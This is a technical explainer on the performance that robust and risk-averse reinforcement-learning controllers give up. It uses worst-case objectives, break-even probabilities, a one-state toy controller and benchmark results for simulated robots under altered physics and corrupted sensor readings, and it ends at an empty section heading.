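# What robust and risk-averse controllers give up: measured performance losses in benchmarks, robots, vehicles and process plants

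## What does a robust controller give up, and how is the loss measured?

A robust controller is a control rule designed to keep working when the real system differs from the mathematical model used to design it. For example, a robot may carry a heavier load than planned, a sensor may drift, or a reactor may receive a different feedstock. In 1978 John Doyle showed that the optimal controller for a standard textbook problem can be so close to instability that a tiny modelling error makes the system unstable. Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns a control rule by trial and error from a reward signal, can fail in the same way. In *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Venkataraman and Seiler (2018) used reinforcement learning on Doyle's problem and got a controller almost as fragile as the optimal one.

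Robust controllers tend to give up some performance in exchange for protection. A walking robot that must not fall on ice will probably take shorter steps on dry ground too, and a plant that must never overheat will run cooler than it could. Scheftelowitsch and Hashemi (2017), in *Multi-Objective Approaches to Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Parameters*, warn that hedging against an unlikely worst case can reduce return everywhere else. The size of the measured loss depends a good deal on which performance measure researchers choose.

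### The ordinary objective and the robust one

A policy π is a rule that maps what the controller has observed so far to its next action. A model P gives the probability of each next state for every state and action. The return, J(π, P), is the expected total reward from running the policy on the model. In *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Grand-Clément (2026) multiplies the reward at step t by γᵗ, with a discount factor γ below 1, so that the total stays finite and later rewards count for less. Control engineers usually add up costs instead, which is otherwise equivalent, with a low cost corresponding to a high return.

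The nominal model P₀ is the designer's single best guess, perhaps a physics simulator, perhaps a set of averages over logged data. Ordinary design takes the guess at face value:

choose π to maximise J(π, P₀)

Robust design starts from an uncertainty set U, the collection of models the designer wants protection against. U could hold every model whose transition probabilities lie within some distance ε of the logged averages. The designer then looks for the policy whose lowest return over the set is as high as possible:

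choose π to maximise the minimum of J(π, P) over all P in U

The robust objective can be read as a game in which the designer picks a policy and an adversary then picks the member of U that hurts that policy most. Panaganti and Kalathil's *Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model* (2021) gives a formal reason to use this objective. It constructs a case with two possible models in which the best policy for one of them falls short of the robust policy, in the worst case, by an amount proportional to 1/(1−γ). No policy could fall short by more than that order of magnitude, so the best policy for the wrong model can be about as bad as an arbitrary one. Panaganti and Kalathil built the case to show this, and the loss is smaller in most systems.

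In the formula, the loss arises because the robust objective gives the nominal model no more weight than the least plausible model in U. Xu and Mannor criticize this in *The Robustness-Performance Tradeoff in Markov Decision Processes*, and add that designers often set the boundary of U by an ad hoc rule, although the resulting policy depends heavily on that boundary.

The shape of the set matters as well as its size. A common assumption, which *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adopts, lets the adversary choose the worst transition for each state and action separately. Some structure of this kind is hard to do without, because Grand-Clément shows that for a general set, even computing the worst-case return of one fixed policy can be NP-hard, meaning that no efficient method is known or expected. But separate choices let the adversary combine bad transitions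 that would never happen together. Goyal and Grand-Clément, in *Robust Markov Decision Process* (2018), computed the worst-case return of one unprotected policy over two sets. It was 85.46 over a set that let the adversary treat every state independently, and 90.04 over a set that tied the deviations together through a few common factors. Robust optimisation raised the worst-case return to 86.62 on the first set but did not improve it on the second, where the unprotected policy was already as safe as the robust one.

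Engineers get protection in four main ways:

- Training against an adversary sets a second learner to disturb the policy while it trains, for instance by pushing on the foot of a simulated hopping robot.
- Domain randomization redraws the simulator's physical parameters between episodes, so that one policy has to cope with all of them.
- Risk-averse objectives replace the average return with a measure that leans towards bad outcomes, such as conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average over the worst fraction of outcomes.
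- Robust model predictive control (robust MPC) plans a short way ahead, carries out the first step and plans again, and every plan must satisfy the constraints for every disturbance in the set.

Unlike the other methods, domain randomization departs from the robust formula by maximising the average over the set instead of the minimum.

### Four different returns

Suppose a researcher writes that a robust policy "performs better". Better on what? There are at least four candidates.

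Nominal return, J(π, P₀), is the total reward the policy collects when the system behaves exactly as the nominal model predicts. Papers on corrupted sensor readings call it natural or clean reward. A drop in nominal return measures the performance a controller gives up for protection when nothing goes wrong.

Researchers can also average the return over the uncertainty set, usually by laying a uniform grid over the physical parameters. This average can be far from the nominal return. *RRLS* (Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of simulated robots with altered physics, lists a range of 0.1 to 3.0 for the torso mass of the one-legged Hopper in its harder versions. The reference value is 3.53, so the nominal robot is outside the set and its return cannot be worked out from the average.

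Worst-case return is the lowest return over the set, or in practice over the cases the researchers tested. It can move in the opposite direction from the average. Zouitine and colleagues score each method on a scale where 0 is a standard learning algorithm trained only on the reference physics and 1 is M2TD3, a method that trains for the worst case. Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning (RARL), which trains against an adversary that pushes the robot, scored 0.33 on worst-case return and −0.30 on average return over the set, across five robots. Both scores vary by around 0.7 across training runs, so the exact values are unreliable, though the average score fell clearly below the baseline on HalfCheetah and Hopper. Neither score measures nominal return, so they don't show what RARL gives up on the unaltered robot.

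The last measure is the return on the real system, which is what its owner receives. *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret* (2016) defines performance loss as the return of the best possible policy on the true system minus the return of the chosen policy there. The worst-case return is a lower bound on the real return only if the true system lies inside the uncertainty set U. Grand-Clément gives a probabilistic version as an exercise. If designers build U from data so that it contains the true system with 95% probability, the robust policy's real return will be at least its computed worst case with at least 95% probability. If U does not contain the true system, the guarantee no longer holds, and the robust policy may still sacrifice performance.

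A fifth quantity, the drop from nominal to worst-case return within a single policy, is easily confused with the performance given up for robustness. The method in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) maximises nominal return while capping this drop at a chosen fraction of nominal return, say 10%. That constraint is sensible, but the drop alone can mislead, because a robot that stands still under all conditions has a drop of zero. Measuring the performance given up requires comparing two policies on the same model.

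### Price and break-even

Call the best non-robust policy π₀ and the robust policy π₁. The price of robustness is the nominal return that the designer gives up:

L = J(π₀, P₀) − J(π₁, P₀)

Now let some disturbance turn the model into P₁. The gain from protection is

G = J(π₁, P₁) − J(π₀, P₁)

If the disturbance occurs in a fraction p of runs, protection loses L in the other 1 − p and gains G in p of them. The two balance when (1 − p)L = pG, which gives the break-even probability

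p* = L / (L + G)

In an invented example, a delivery robot's ordinary policy scores 100 on a dry floor and 40 on a wet one, while its robust policy scores 95 and 85. The robust policy's loss on a dry floor, L, is 5, and its gain on a wet floor, G, is 45. The two policies therefore have the same average score when the probability of a wet floor, p*, is 5/50, or 10%. The robust policy scores higher on average if the floor is wet one day in five, but lower if it is wet one day in fifty.

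Physicians have long used this rule. *The threshold model revisited* describes Pauker and Kassirer's threshold model, which gives the probability of disease at which treating and not treating have equal expected value. *Dual Processing Model for Medical Decision-Making* writes this probability as 1/(1 + benefit/harm), which is the same formula if L is the harm of needless treatment and G is the benefit of needed treatment.

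Xu and Mannor computed the loss for a machine-replacement problem. Each period, an operator must decide whether to replace a wearing machine at a known price or keep running it at a cost known only to lie in an interval, which widens as the machine wears. The policy that is cheapest at the nominal costs comes to 16.79, and to 29.28 if every running cost is at the top of its interval. The policy with the best worst case comes to 18.76 and 25.68, respectively. So L is 1.97, or about 12% of the nominal cost, G is 3.60, and p* is 35%. Full protection would lower the average cost only if all the costs were at their highest in more than a third of runs, which is a high rate for a worst case. Xu and Mannor recommend computing the whole curve of policies between the two extremes and letting the decision maker choose a point on it.

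Because p* compares average performance, an owner who could not survive a single bad run has reason to choose the robust policy even when the disturbance's frequency is well below p*. G is also specific to one disturbance. A policy that guards against a heavier load may do worse than the ordinary policy under a lighter one. G is then negative for the lighter load, and light loads cannot justify the robust policy however often they occur.

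The loss also depends on whether the policy can learn while it runs. In a small example from Grand-Clément, one action always leads to a good state worth 1 and another to a bad state worth 0. The choice recurs every second step, and the designer does not know which action is which. Suppose the nominal model assumes that action 1 is the good one, and γ is 0.9. A policy that always takes action 1 returns 4.74 if the assumption is right and 0 if it is wrong. The best robust policy that cannot use its own history tosses a coin every time and returns 2.37 either way, so it loses half the nominal return. A policy that tosses the coin once and then sticks with whichever action works returns 4.29 either way. A simple calculation shows that starting with action 1 and switching if it fails returns 3.84 if the assumption is wrong and the full 4.74 if it is right, so this policy loses nothing on the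 nominal model. Both learning policies rely on identifying the good action after a single step, which is possible in few real systems.

### A controller small enough to solve exactly

The following calculation has one state and one unknown, so every quantity above has an exact value. Let x be the distance from a target and u the push that the controller applies, and let the next distance be

x' = x + b·u

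where b is the strength of the actuator. The controller pushes back in proportion to the distance, u = −k·x, and the designer chooses the gain k. Each step costs x² + 0.1u², so the designer wants to reach the target quickly without pushing too hard.

Substituting the control rule gives x' = (1 − bk)x. The distance shrinks by the same factor at every step, the costs form a geometric series, and the total cost from x = 1 is

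(1 + 0.1k²) / (2bk − b²k²)

as long as bk lies between 0 and 2. If bk is above 2, each push overshoots by more than the original error, the distance grows, and the total is infinite.

For the nominal guess, b = 1, the best gain is k = 0.916, at a cost of 1.092. A designer may instead want protection against a range of actuator strengths. A weak actuator corrects too slowly and a strong one overshoots. The minimax gain (the gain with the lowest worst-case cost) gives the same cost at both ends of the range. In this problem, it equals 2 divided by the sum of the two end values.

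| Range of b | Gain k | Cost at b = 1 | Rise over the best nominal cost | Worst cost in the range | Worst cost with k = 0.916 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 only | 0.916 | 1.092 | none | 1.092 | 1.092 |
| 0.5 to 1.8 | 0.870 | 1.094 | 0.2% | 1.581 | 1.872 |
| 0.5 to 2.5 | 0.667 | 1.175 | 7.6% | 1.880 | infinite |
| 0.5 to 4 | 0.444 | 1.475 | 35% | 2.581 | infinite |

Protection up to b = 1.8 raises the nominal cost by 0.2% and cuts the worst cost by 16%. If the only alternative to b = 1 is b = 1.8, the nominal loss L is 0.0026 and the worst-case gain G is 0.292, so protection lowers the average cost when the strong actuator occurs in more than about 0.9% of runs.

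At b = 2.5 the nominal gain is unstable, and the error grows by 29% at every step. After ten steps its cost is about 265, while the cost with a gain of 0.667 stays below 1.9. The protection carries a noticeable loss of 7.6%, but this is justified if at least about one in 3,000 ten-step runs meets b = 2.5. A large L is therefore an argument against protection only when the disturbance is rarer than p* or cannot happen.

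The loss rises so steeply because the cost curve is flat at its minimum, where the gain is 0.916. A small shift from that gain adds almost no loss, but the loss grows somewhat faster than the square of the shift. From the narrowest range to the widest, the shift grows tenfold and the loss about 146-fold. This explanation applies only when the minimum is smooth. If the best operating point lies against a hard limit, such as a maximum temperature, even the first degree of backing away from the limit reduces performance.

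The same toy example shows how the choice of measure can hide the performance loss. The nominal gain is 0.916, and the robust gain for the range 0.5 to 1.8 is 0.870. The robust gain has a slightly higher nominal cost, 1.094 against 1.092, but a lower cost averaged uniformly over the range, 1.219 against 1.256, and a much lower worst-case cost. A report that gave only the average and the worst case would therefore show no loss. If the real actuator were weak, with b = 0.5, the robust gain would have a cost of 1.581 against 1.535 for the nominal gain, a 3% loss, because the robust gain protects against an unexpectedly strong actuator. With the robust gain designed for the widest range, the cost would be much higher, 2.581 against 1.535.

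The loss depends as much on what is uncertain as on how uncertain it is. If the unknown had been random zero-mean pushes on x instead of the actuator's strength, the best gain would have stayed at 0.916 and the loss would have been zero, because the optimal gain does not depend on the noise when the controller measures the full state exactly. The noise does matter when the controller has only noisy measurements of the state. For this case, Taşkesen, Iancu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimality of Linear Policies in Distributionally Robust Linear Quadratic Control*, computed policies that guard against misjudged noise distributions. The robust policy cut worst-case cost significantly, with virtually no loss when the nominal distribution was right. In effect, they design for somewhat larger noise than expected.

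Designing for more process noise does not protect a controller against actuator errors. On Doyle's problem, the optimal controller becomes unstable if the actuator is 0.07% stronger than the model assumes, and Venkataraman and Seiler found that doing so shrinks that margin further. Multiplying the control signal by a random factor during training did help. They tried ranges up to ±40%, with 20 training runs at each setting, and wider ranges increased both the stability margin and the nominal cost.

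## How much return do policies trained for altered physics lose on simulated robots?

Doyle's problem has one uncertain number, the strength of the actuator, but a simulated robot has dozens, including the mass of each limb, the friction of the floor and the strength of each motor. Researchers mostly study these uncertainties on a few standard robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. Hopper has one leg, Walker has two, HalfCheetah is a flat two-legged runner and Ant has four legs. All four earn reward mainly by moving forward, so a high return means that the robot travelled far.

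The effect on return varies greatly between methods. On simulated HalfCheetah robots with altered masses and friction, training against an adversary cut average return by 91% compared with ordinary training, while domain randomization raised it by 163%. Measuring the return lost to robustness requires comparing the policies on the unaltered robot instead. There is less evidence for that comparison, and it suggests a small loss or sometimes a gain.

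### How the methods train

The ordinary learners behind these methods train two neural networks. The actor chooses the action, so it is the policy π. The critic, Q(s, a), estimates the return that will follow if the robot takes action a in state s. When the robot moves from s to a new state s′ and collects reward r, training pulls the critic's estimate towards

r + γQ(s′, π(s′))

and then shifts the actor towards actions with higher estimates. DDPG, a learner from 2015, works like this, and TD3 is an improved version of it. Robust methods change either the experience that the networks learn from or the critic's target.

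In robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL), which Pinto and colleagues introduced in 2017, an adversary pushes the robot and gains whatever reward the robot loses. Training improves the robot's policy for a block of updates while the adversary stays fixed, then improves the adversary while the robot's policy stays fixed. The adversary's forces have a limit, which *RobustRLlib*, a library and benchmark of robust learning algorithms (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026), sets at 5 newtons on Hopper's foot. Because the adversary keeps targeting the robot's current weak points, the robot gets most of its practice there and little at running undisturbed. A gait that can withstand a shove at any moment is also probably slower than one that can't.

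An adversary that is too strong can stop the robot from learning anything, which may be why Chen and colleagues limited the adversary on some tasks. In one version of their car-racing task, the adversary applies no force with probability one half, and the driver gets five blocks of updates for each block the adversary gets.

Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, gave the adversary a share of the robot's commands instead. A number α between 0 and 1 sets the size of the share. In the probabilistic version, the adversary's action replaces the robot's with probability α, which resembles an occasional push. In the blended version, the robot always executes

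(1 − α)·a + α·ā

where a is the actor's action and ā is the adversary's. For their main tests they chose α = 0.1. If a motor accepts commands between −1 and 1, an actor that asks for full power then gets at least 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 of it.

Training runs in a loop. The robot collects experience with the mixed actions, the actor takes one or more steps that raise the critic's estimate, and the adversary takes one step that lowers it. In the probabilistic version, the critic's target becomes

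r + γ[(1 − α)Q(s′, π(s′)) + αQ(s′, π̄(s′))]

where π̄ is the adversary's policy. A state in which one wrong command would topple the robot therefore gets a lower value, even if the robot would normally pass through it safely. The actor learns to avoid such states, and fast running probably involves a lot of them. Tessler and colleagues expected protection against changes of mass as well, on the grounds that a heavier robot behaves as if someone were pushing against its movements. The designer only has to choose α and does not need to list which masses might change, or by how much.

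Robust MPO changes the critic's target and leaves the robot's experience alone. MPO is an actor–critic learner from DeepMind, and Mankowitz, Levine and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification*, made it robust as follows. The robot always acts in the nominal simulator. For each step, the algorithm also works out where the same action would have led under three altered models, for example with three different pole lengths in a pole-balancing task. The critic's target then uses the worst of the three next states:

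r + γ · min over p of Q(s′ₚ, π(s′ₚ))

where s′ₚ is the next state under model p. A softer variant takes the mean of the three instead of the minimum. On nine tasks, with five training runs each, both variants outperformed ordinary MPO on altered robots that neither had met in training. The robust learners see more next states than the ordinary one, so Mankowitz and colleagues also gave the ordinary learner many more samples, and more varied ones. It still did poorly, which suggests that the gain did not come from extra data.

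Max-min TD3 (M2TD3), from 2022, adds the physical parameters p as a third input to the critic, so Q(s, a, p) estimates the return on a robot with those masses and that friction. An adversary searches the uncertainty set for the p with the lowest estimate, the actor changes to raise the estimate at that p, and the two steps alternate. The adversary can pick different physics in every state, which is a harsher assumption than one robot with fixed bad parameters.

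Domain randomization changes the physics between episodes but otherwise trains the learner as usual, without an adversary. Any loss on the nominal robot comes from using a single policy for every robot in the range. A policy without memory can't identify which robot it is running on, so it can't adapt its gait.

### Very large changes of mass and friction

Zouitine and colleagues compared four of these methods with plain TD3, leaving out robust MPO. They built every method on TD3 with the same network design. The five tasks used the four robots above and HumanoidStandup, in which a humanoid has to get up from the ground. They trained each method ten times with different seeds, for five million steps per run. They then tested every policy on a grid of altered robots, varying three parameters at once and running five episodes at each grid point.

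The changes to the physics are very large. Ant's front left leg has a reference mass of 0.04, and the tested range runs from 0.01 to 3.0, so the heaviest leg has 75 times the reference mass. HalfCheetah's friction goes up to ten times its reference value. TD3 was trained only on the reference robot, so it has little chance on an Ant with the heaviest leg. Beating TD3 on this grid is therefore easy, and a method that does so may still be worse on the reference robot.

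On the suite's scale, from 0 for plain TD3 to 1 for M2TD3, the averages over the five tasks were:

| Method | Worst case | Average over the set |
|---|---|---|
| Plain TD3 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Domain randomization | 0.52 | 1.68 |
| M2TD3 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| RARL | 0.33 | −0.30 |
| Action-robust (blended) | −0.58 | −0.58 |

M2TD3 and randomization, unlike RARL, improved on plain TD3 in both columns. Action-robust training did worse than plain TD3 in both, although most of its worst-case score comes from one task, HumanoidStandup, where results varied too much between runs to be very informative. Without that task, its worst-case score would be about −0.18.

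The raw returns are more informative than the scaled ones because they show how large the trades were. For two of the robots, with the standard deviation over the ten runs, they were:

| Method | Ant, worst case | Ant, average | HalfCheetah, worst case | HalfCheetah, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain TD3 | −124 ± 824 | 2,600 ± 1,469 | −546 ± 159 | 2,351 ± 357 |
| Domain randomization | 20 ± 395 | 7,501 ± 143 | 2,211 ± 916 | 6,170 ± 443 |
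| M2TD3 | 2,323 ± 649 | 5,577 ± 317 | 2,032 ± 410 | 4,001 ± 315 |
| RARL | 960 ± 744 | 4,651 ± 395 | −212 ± 219 | 207 ± 887 |
| Action-robust | −745 ± 485 | 4,198 ± 91 | −819 ± 63 | 1,389 ± 283 |

RARL made a poor trade on HalfCheetah, gaining 334 points in the worst case but losing 2,144 on average. If an owner sometimes had an average robot from this set and sometimes the worst one, the break-even formula implies that RARL would be the better choice only if the worst robot turned up in at least about 87% of runs. This assumes that the same robot is worst for both policies, which may not be true. RARL's average of 207 also means that the robot barely moved forward, so the policy is close to one that stands still under all conditions.

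RARL made a similar trade on Hopper, gaining 101 points in the worst case but losing 457 on average, or 62% of the average return. On Walker the average fell by 16%, which is within the variation between runs. But on Ant, RARL beat plain TD3 on both measures, and its average was 79% higher. RARL's lower averages may be partly due to unfinished training. On Walker, TD3 and randomization improved quickly at the start, while RARL levelled off only towards the end of the five million steps.

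Domain randomization had the best average on all five tasks, as expected, since it is the only one of these methods that optimises that average. Its worst case is less reliable. On Ant it nearly tripled the average return but left the worst case at about zero. A learner that maximises an average loses little by failing on a small part of the set, such as the cases where three masses are extreme at once. On HalfCheetah, randomization did as well as M2TD3 in the worst case. Zouitine and colleagues suggest that this robot is well balanced whatever its mass or friction, so training for the worst case adds little.

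Randomization is arguably a better baseline for M2TD3 than plain TD3, because an engineer who knows that the masses will vary would at least use randomization. M2TD3 plans for the minimum return, whereas randomization plans for the average. Compared with randomization, M2TD3 lost 26% of average return on Ant, 35% on HalfCheetah, 29% on Hopper, 7% on Walker and 1% on HumanoidStandup. It clearly improved worst-case return only on Ant, from 20 to 2,323. On the other four robots, the difference in worst-case return was within the variation between runs, and on HalfCheetah it slightly favoured randomization.

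Mankowitz and colleagues reported in 2019 that their worst-case training outperformed domain randomization. The later benchmark shows that this ranking can reverse depending on the measure used, but it does not directly contradict their result because it used a different worst-case method.

### Changes of 10% to 40%

Chen and colleagues tested more algorithms, with much smaller and more realistic changes than a leg 75 times too heavy. Their main comparison has 14 robust algorithms and 6 standard ones. Some learn online, by acting in the simulator, and others offline, from a fixed log of past behaviour. The tasks include Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker, as well as robot arms, mazes, a racing car and a lunar lander. The 220 altered conditions, split evenly between online and offline algorithms, have four levels of severity. For the three walking and running robots, the mildest level multiplies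 gravity, body shape or motor strength by 0.9 or 1.1, and the strongest by 0.6 or 1.4. Each algorithm had five training runs. For most tasks, a score of 0 corresponds to random actions and 100 to an expert or some other strong reference.

The robust group scored higher at every level, leading by 10.3 points at the mildest and 5.1 at the strongest. Both groups scored lower as the changes grew.

The robust group's lead halved as the changes to the physics grew, which is the opposite of what the usual account of robustness predicts. If robust training lowers performance under nominal conditions and raises it under disturbance, the robust group should be behind or level when the changes are small and pull ahead as they grow. All four levels involve altered physics, so none of them directly measures how much return robust training loses under nominal conditions. Still, a group that leads by 10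 points when gravity is 10% off is unlikely to be far behind when gravity is exactly right.

One reason the lead would shrink is the limited range of physics that the methods trained on. Chen and colleagues' randomized learner drew gravity, body shape and motor strength from 0.9 to 1.1 times nominal on the walking and running robots. That range covers only the mildest test level, a 10% change. The other three levels lie outside it, so the training can't be expected to help much at 40%.

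The other reason is that part of the lead has nothing to do with robustness. The robust algorithms build on different ordinary learners, and some of those are simply strong. Chen and colleagues therefore also compared each robust method with its own base learner, where it had one:

| Family of robust methods | Lead over all standard learners | Lead over its own base learner | 95% interval for the lead over its own base learner |
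|---|---|---|---|
| Online, altered simulator (RARL, randomization) | 9.6 | 6.6 | 3.8 to 9.6 |
| Online, altered learning rule | 9.5 | 5.5 | 2.8 to 8.3 |
| Offline, altered learning rule | 2.9 | 3.8 | 0.8 to 6.4 |
| Offline, altered data | 7.6 | −0.1 | −2.7 to 2.1 |
| Offline, generated futures | 9.8 | 2.5 | −0.3 to 4.9 |

The methods in the last row, which train on futures generated by a learned model, lead the other families, but about three quarters of that lead disappears when they are compared with their common base learner. The online methods with an altered learning rule are harder to compare with their base learner, because two of the three trained for about five million steps and the base learner for two million. The comparison in the first row is fairer, because RARL and randomization trained for the same number of steps as the learners they build on. They were still 6.6 points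 ahead over the whole range of changes.

RARL had a lower average return than TD3 on three of five robots in the 2024 benchmark, while the family of methods that includes RARL outperformed its base learner in the 2026 benchmark. The benchmarks differ in the base learner, the tasks and, most of all, the size of the changes. The family's score also averages RARL's results with those of randomization, which may account for most of the gain. The 2026 result therefore doesn't show that RARL no longer loses return.

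Chen and colleagues also tested how well robustness to one kind of disturbance carries over to others, using 44 further disturbances on Hopper. The randomized learner was the best online method under altered physics and when commands reached the motors late, although it had never trained with delays. An algorithm that trains against falsified sensor readings did best when motor commands were disturbed. So the type of disturbance a method targets is a poor guide to where it does well.

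No method came close to full protection. When several changes were combined, including altered masses, noisy motors and delays, the best online and offline methods both fell below half of their nominal scores. Altered physics lowered scores more than any other single source of change. On Hopper, delay alone cut the score by about two thirds, because a balancing robot falls over when it reacts late.

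Some losses do not appear in the return. In a simulated drawer-opening task, a robot arm policy trained with domain randomization succeeded in 99.6% of episodes under physics outside its training range. But it exceeded the allowed joint strain in every episode, which would presumably wear out the arm. SPiDR, a method that adds a safety limit to randomization, had the same success rate and stayed within the strain limit in 84% of episodes.

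In *Robust Gymnasium*, Gu, Shi and colleagues (2025) cover more kinds of disturbance, with over sixty tasks in which noise or an adversary can corrupt the robot's observations, actions or environment. They tested OMPO, a learner designed for changing physics, on an Ant whose gravity swung between normal and double while the wind varied. Its return was significantly lower than on an unchanging Ant, and it also dropped on a Hopper whose torso and foot changed length. Both results compare OMPO only with itself, so they show that its protection against changing physics was incomplete, but not how much return it gave up for that protection.

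### Can training under attack raise nominal return?

Tessler and colleagues claimed in 2019 that action-robust policies outperformed DDPG on most of their MuJoCo tasks, even without any disturbance. If so, training for robustness increased return on those tasks instead of reducing it.

A robust policy can't earn more return than π₀ on the nominal model if π₀ really is the best policy for that model. A measured gain means that the ordinary learner stopped short of the best policy and that the adversary somehow helped the robust learner reach a higher return. The claim is therefore more about training than about robustness, and it could hold for a weak learner but not for a strong one.

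Two of Tessler and colleagues' experiments support this reading. Learners like DDPG normally add random noise to their behaviour to discover better actions. The probabilistic version beat the baseline on Hopper without this noise, so the adversary's interruptions were apparently enough to make the robot explore. When Tessler and colleagues trained both versions on experience collected without interference, the blended version kept its advantage. This suggests that its advantage comes from the altered training objective, perhaps because that objective discourages policies that depend on very precise commands. The probabilistic version needed both the altered objective and the interruptions.

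The results also depended heavily on the settings. For the probabilistic version, performance on Hopper peaked with α between 0.10 and 0.15. For the blended version, small changes in settings could change performance radically, with no clear pattern. When Tessler and colleagues gave the adversary more updates than the actor, performance fell.

Zouitine and colleagues computed the blended version's score of −0.58 on robots with altered masses and friction, so it doesn't refute the claim, which concerns the unaltered robot. The score is, however, evidence against the idea that a policy trained against bad commands will also cope with changes of mass, at least very large ones. With α at 0.1, the adversary can take away about a fifth of a motor's full power. The effect may resemble that of a somewhat heavier leg, but hardly that of a leg 75 times too heavy.

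Another of their results comes closer to testing the claim. After training, they ran each action-robust policy against its own adversary. This adversary interferes with commands and leaves masses alone, so the robot should have its reference physics. The policies' returns were high, and on two of the three robots below they were close to the expert scores that Chen and colleagues use as a reference:

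| Robot | Action-robust, own adversary active | Action-robust, average over altered robots | Expert reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 10,990 | 1,389 | 12,135 |
| Hopper | 3,140 | 340 | 3,234 |
| Walker | 5,170 | 1,501 | 4,592 |

On Walker, the policy beat the expert score with an adversary acting against it. The expert scores come from a different set of experiments, so differences of about 10% mean little. The comparison also lacks plain TD3's return on the same unaltered robots, which a fair test would need. Still, these policies were clearly competent on the robot they trained on, and they performed badly when its body changed. Action-robust training probably reduces nominal return only slightly on these three robots. It is unclear whether it increases nominal return when the baseline is TD3 instead of DDPG, and Chen and colleagues did not test it.

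Gu and colleagues saw hints of the same effect with other kinds of disturbance. They trained PPO, a widely used standard learner, on HalfCheetah with random noise added to its rewards, then tested it without noise. Their results suggest that the noise may have improved its return. PCRPO, a safety-constrained learner, also did better on Walker with disturbances than without them, but its return fell when the noise was on the robot's observations. These few learning curves on two robots show at most that some noise sometimes helps.

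Tessler and colleagues also report that the probabilistic version did clearly worse than plain DDPG on InvertedPendulum, where a cart has to balance a pole. They say this may be because they had tuned the settings on Hopper, or because an adversary with too large a share of the commands can make balancing impossible to learn. The result also fits the idea that the gains come from repairing poor training. Balancing a pole is one of the easiest tasks in the field, so plain DDPG probably left little to repair, and the adversary could only hurt performance.

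## How much return is lost by guarding against corrupted sensor readings?

A robot can fail because its policy acts on false sensor readings, even when its body and surroundings behave exactly as the nominal model predicts. The better defences reduce nominal return only slightly on Hopper, Walker and Ant, and sometimes raise it. On HalfCheetah, their measured loss ranges from 4% to 46% and is largest where the unprotected robot ran fastest.

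### True state, false reading

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, defined the state-adversarial setting that most later work uses. At each step, an adversary replaces the reading of the robot's true state s with ŝ, and the policy chooses its action from ŝ. The robot then takes that action from s, which the adversary cannot change. The adversary can shift each component of the reading by at most ε. Researchers first rescale the readings to a standard deviation of 1, so ε = 0.15 allows an error of up to 15% of a reading's standard deviation. That is small for a single sensor, but Ant has 111 readings, and the adversary can shift all of them at once in whatever direction does the most harm.

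Whether guarding against corrupted readings must reduce return depends on how far the adversary can make the controller mistake one state for another. Zhang and colleagues give an example with three states, in which the best action in the first state differs from the best action in the other two. If an adversary reports the first state as the second, and the others as the first, the policy that is best with true readings always picks the wrong action and earns nothing. A policy that acts at random ignores the readings, so it still earns something under this attack, but it earns less than the best policy when the readings are true.

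In *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*, Li, Lv and colleagues (2025) consider a weaker adversary, limited to readings that leave the best action unchanged. The policy that performs best on accurate readings then also performs best under attack, so any measured loss comes from imperfect training. They think most practical tasks meet this condition. But it is hard to meet for motors with continuous commands, because the best command usually changes at least slightly with the state.

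### Smoothing the policy, or training it under attack

One family of defences penalises the policy if a small shift in the reading changes its action. The original version, SA regularisation, adds this term to the training loss for each state the robot visits:

κ · max over ŝ of the distance between π(s) and π(ŝ)

The weight κ sets how much smoothness matters compared with return. To find the worst ŝ, Zhang and colleagues either computed guaranteed bounds on the network's output over all allowed readings or searched with noisy gradient steps.

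They justified the penalty with a bound on the return that an adversary can destroy. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* corrects an error in its constant and gives

drop in return ≤ 2RD / (1 − γ)²

where R is the largest reward in a single step and D, between 0 and 1, is the average change in action probabilities that the adversary can cause. No policy's return can drop by more than 2R/(1 − γ) in any case, so the bound is informative only if D is below 1 − γ, which is 1% for a typical γ of 0.99. It is a reason to try the penalty, but hardly a guarantee.

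Two later methods also consider how much harm a changed action does. RADIAL (2021) works out the lowest probability an adversary could force on each good action and the highest it could force on each bad one, then trains the policy using those worst-case probabilities. WocaR (2022) learns a second critic that estimates the return if the adversary keeps misleading the policy, and favours actions for which that estimate is high. WocaR usually also includes the SA penalty.

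The other family trains the policy under attack. ATLA (2021) alternates between training the robot and training an adversary, as RARL does, but the adversary falsifies sensor readings instead of pushing the robot. This adversary can plan ahead, for example by leading the robot into a fall over several steps, but training it roughly doubles the number of simulator steps. In PA-ATLA (2022), the adversary chooses only the direction in which to shift the robot's action, and a separate calculation finds false readings that produce that shift. On Ant, the adversary therefore sets 8 values, one per action dimension, instead of 111, one per reading.

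Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues (2025), in *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness*, use an example to show why smoothness may not be enough. A traveller can cross a valley by a short, narrow bridge or a longer, wide one. In fog the wide bridge is safer, however steadily the traveller walks. A policy trained under attack can learn to take the wide bridge, but it then takes the longer route on clear days too.

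### Why smoothing can lower or raise nominal return

The one-state controller from the opening section, which applies a push u = −k·x, shows how smoothing can do either. If the reading of x is off by ε, the push is off by kε, so a smoothness penalty lowers k. Lowering k from its best value of 0.916 to 0.444 roughly halves the reaction to a false reading but raises the nominal cost by 35%, because the same k multiplies every reading and the controller also responds more weakly to true ones. A running robot that depends on quick, precise corrections would presumably lose speed for the same reason.

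Suppose poor training left the gain at 1.6, so that every push overshoots the target and the nominal cost is 1.96. A penalty that lowered the gain to 1.2 would cut the cost to 1.19 and make the controller less sensitive to false readings. A neural network has many such reactions, and training may leave some too strong or erratic. Smoothing can remove these, so it may raise the nominal return of a badly trained policy and lower that of a well-trained one.

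### The first measurements

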